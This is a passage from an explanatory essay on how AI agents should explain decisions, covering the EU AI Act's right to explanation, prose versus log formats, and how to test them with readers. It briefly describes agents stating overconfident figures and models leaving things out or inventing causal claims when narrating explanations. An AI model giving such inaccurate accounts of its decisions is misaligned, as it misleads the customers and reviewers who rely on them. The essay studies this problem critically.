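The second part is less clear. The "main elements" of a decision could mean the facts and rules that support it, in which case a justification would be enough, or whatever determined it. The second reading is more natural, since a fact that made no difference is hardly a main element, but the article contains nothing as explicit as the American phrase "actually considered". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge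 decisions effectively. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) likewise says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. If the purpose of an explanation is to let people challenge the decision, it has to include the cause, for the same reason that the refund customer has to know about the note.

It is also uncertain when this right starts. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. The text from the Council of the EU also largely exempts systems that were in use before the high-risk rules begin, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. If a bank refuses someone a loan today, she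 can't be sure that she already has the right.

### What readers gain and lose with prose

Whichever reason the law requires, somebody has to present it in a form the reader can use. A customer is unlikely to read a tool-call log. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for people without technical training to understand, and suggest that language models can translate them. A model can adjust the vocabulary and level of detail to the reader. It can also express doubts and trade-offs that a table has no field for. For example, the refund agent could write that the request was four days late, that the customer's hospital stay was a good reason for an exception, and that it wasn't sure the policy allowed one.

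Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a model's written explanation as an argument to evaluate. A medical model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Because the doctor can check the evidence herself, she can use the argument without assuming it describes how the model works.

An agent's stated confidence needs checking as well. In the fictional trading case from Ren and colleagues, the agent was 90% confident that Nvidia's shares would rise, but its earlier predictions at that level of confidence had been right only 60% of the time. Someone reading only the agent's prose would see the 90% but would need the records to know how much to discount it.

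The main objection to prose explanations is that people believe them too readily. Herrewijnen et al. cite two 2026 studies, by Palta et al. and Fan et al., in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong. They warn that this may make people worse at detecting errors. Expertise probably helps. A doctor may notice bad reasoning in a diagnosis whose technical terms might impress a patient. But a person who has been refused something usually has the least expertise and the most reason to want an accurate answer.

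Basing the prose on a good record reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that when a model turns a faithful technical explanation into a narrative, it can leave things out or invent causal claims. Readers may not notice, as the study of decision-tree explanations found. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the model may write and verifying the result before anyone reads it.

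People could also trust records without good reason. A page of timestamps and field names looks authoritative, and a busy reviewer may approve it without opening the entries. Evidence that people believe fluent prose doesn't show whether they would catch more errors with a log.

### How to compare the formats

To find out, researchers would have to give each format to comparable groups of readers and measure how well each group did its job. They could start with decisions whose causes they had established by replay, including some wrong decisions with convincing explanations. Both formats should contain the same facts at first, since otherwise a difference in results might come from the information rather than its presentation. They could then add the replay results to each format and measure how much they helped.

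Asking readers which format they prefer would mostly measure plausibility. Overall accuracy can mislead as well, because most of an agent's decisions may be correct. Suppose that reviewers who read prose accept 90% of correct decisions and 80% of wrong ones, while reviewers who read records accept 75% and 40%. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, the prose readers judge

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 86.5%

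of them correctly, and the record readers judge

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 74.3%.

Prose appears to do better, although its readers catch only 20% of the wrong decisions and readers of the records catch 60%. With these invented rates, the records would do better only if more than about 27% of the decisions were wrong. Researchers should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately, along with how long readers took. A shop might tolerate more missed errors to save time on small refunds, but a hospital reviewing diagnoses probably wouldn't.

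The measure of success should also differ between readers. For developers, it would be whether their repair removed the fault in new replays, and for auditors, the share of unauthorised or unsupported decisions they found and the number of sound ones they wrongly flagged. For customers, it would be whether they challenged wrong refusals and accepted correct ones. If customers did better with a short letter and auditors with the full record, a business would have good reason to produce both.
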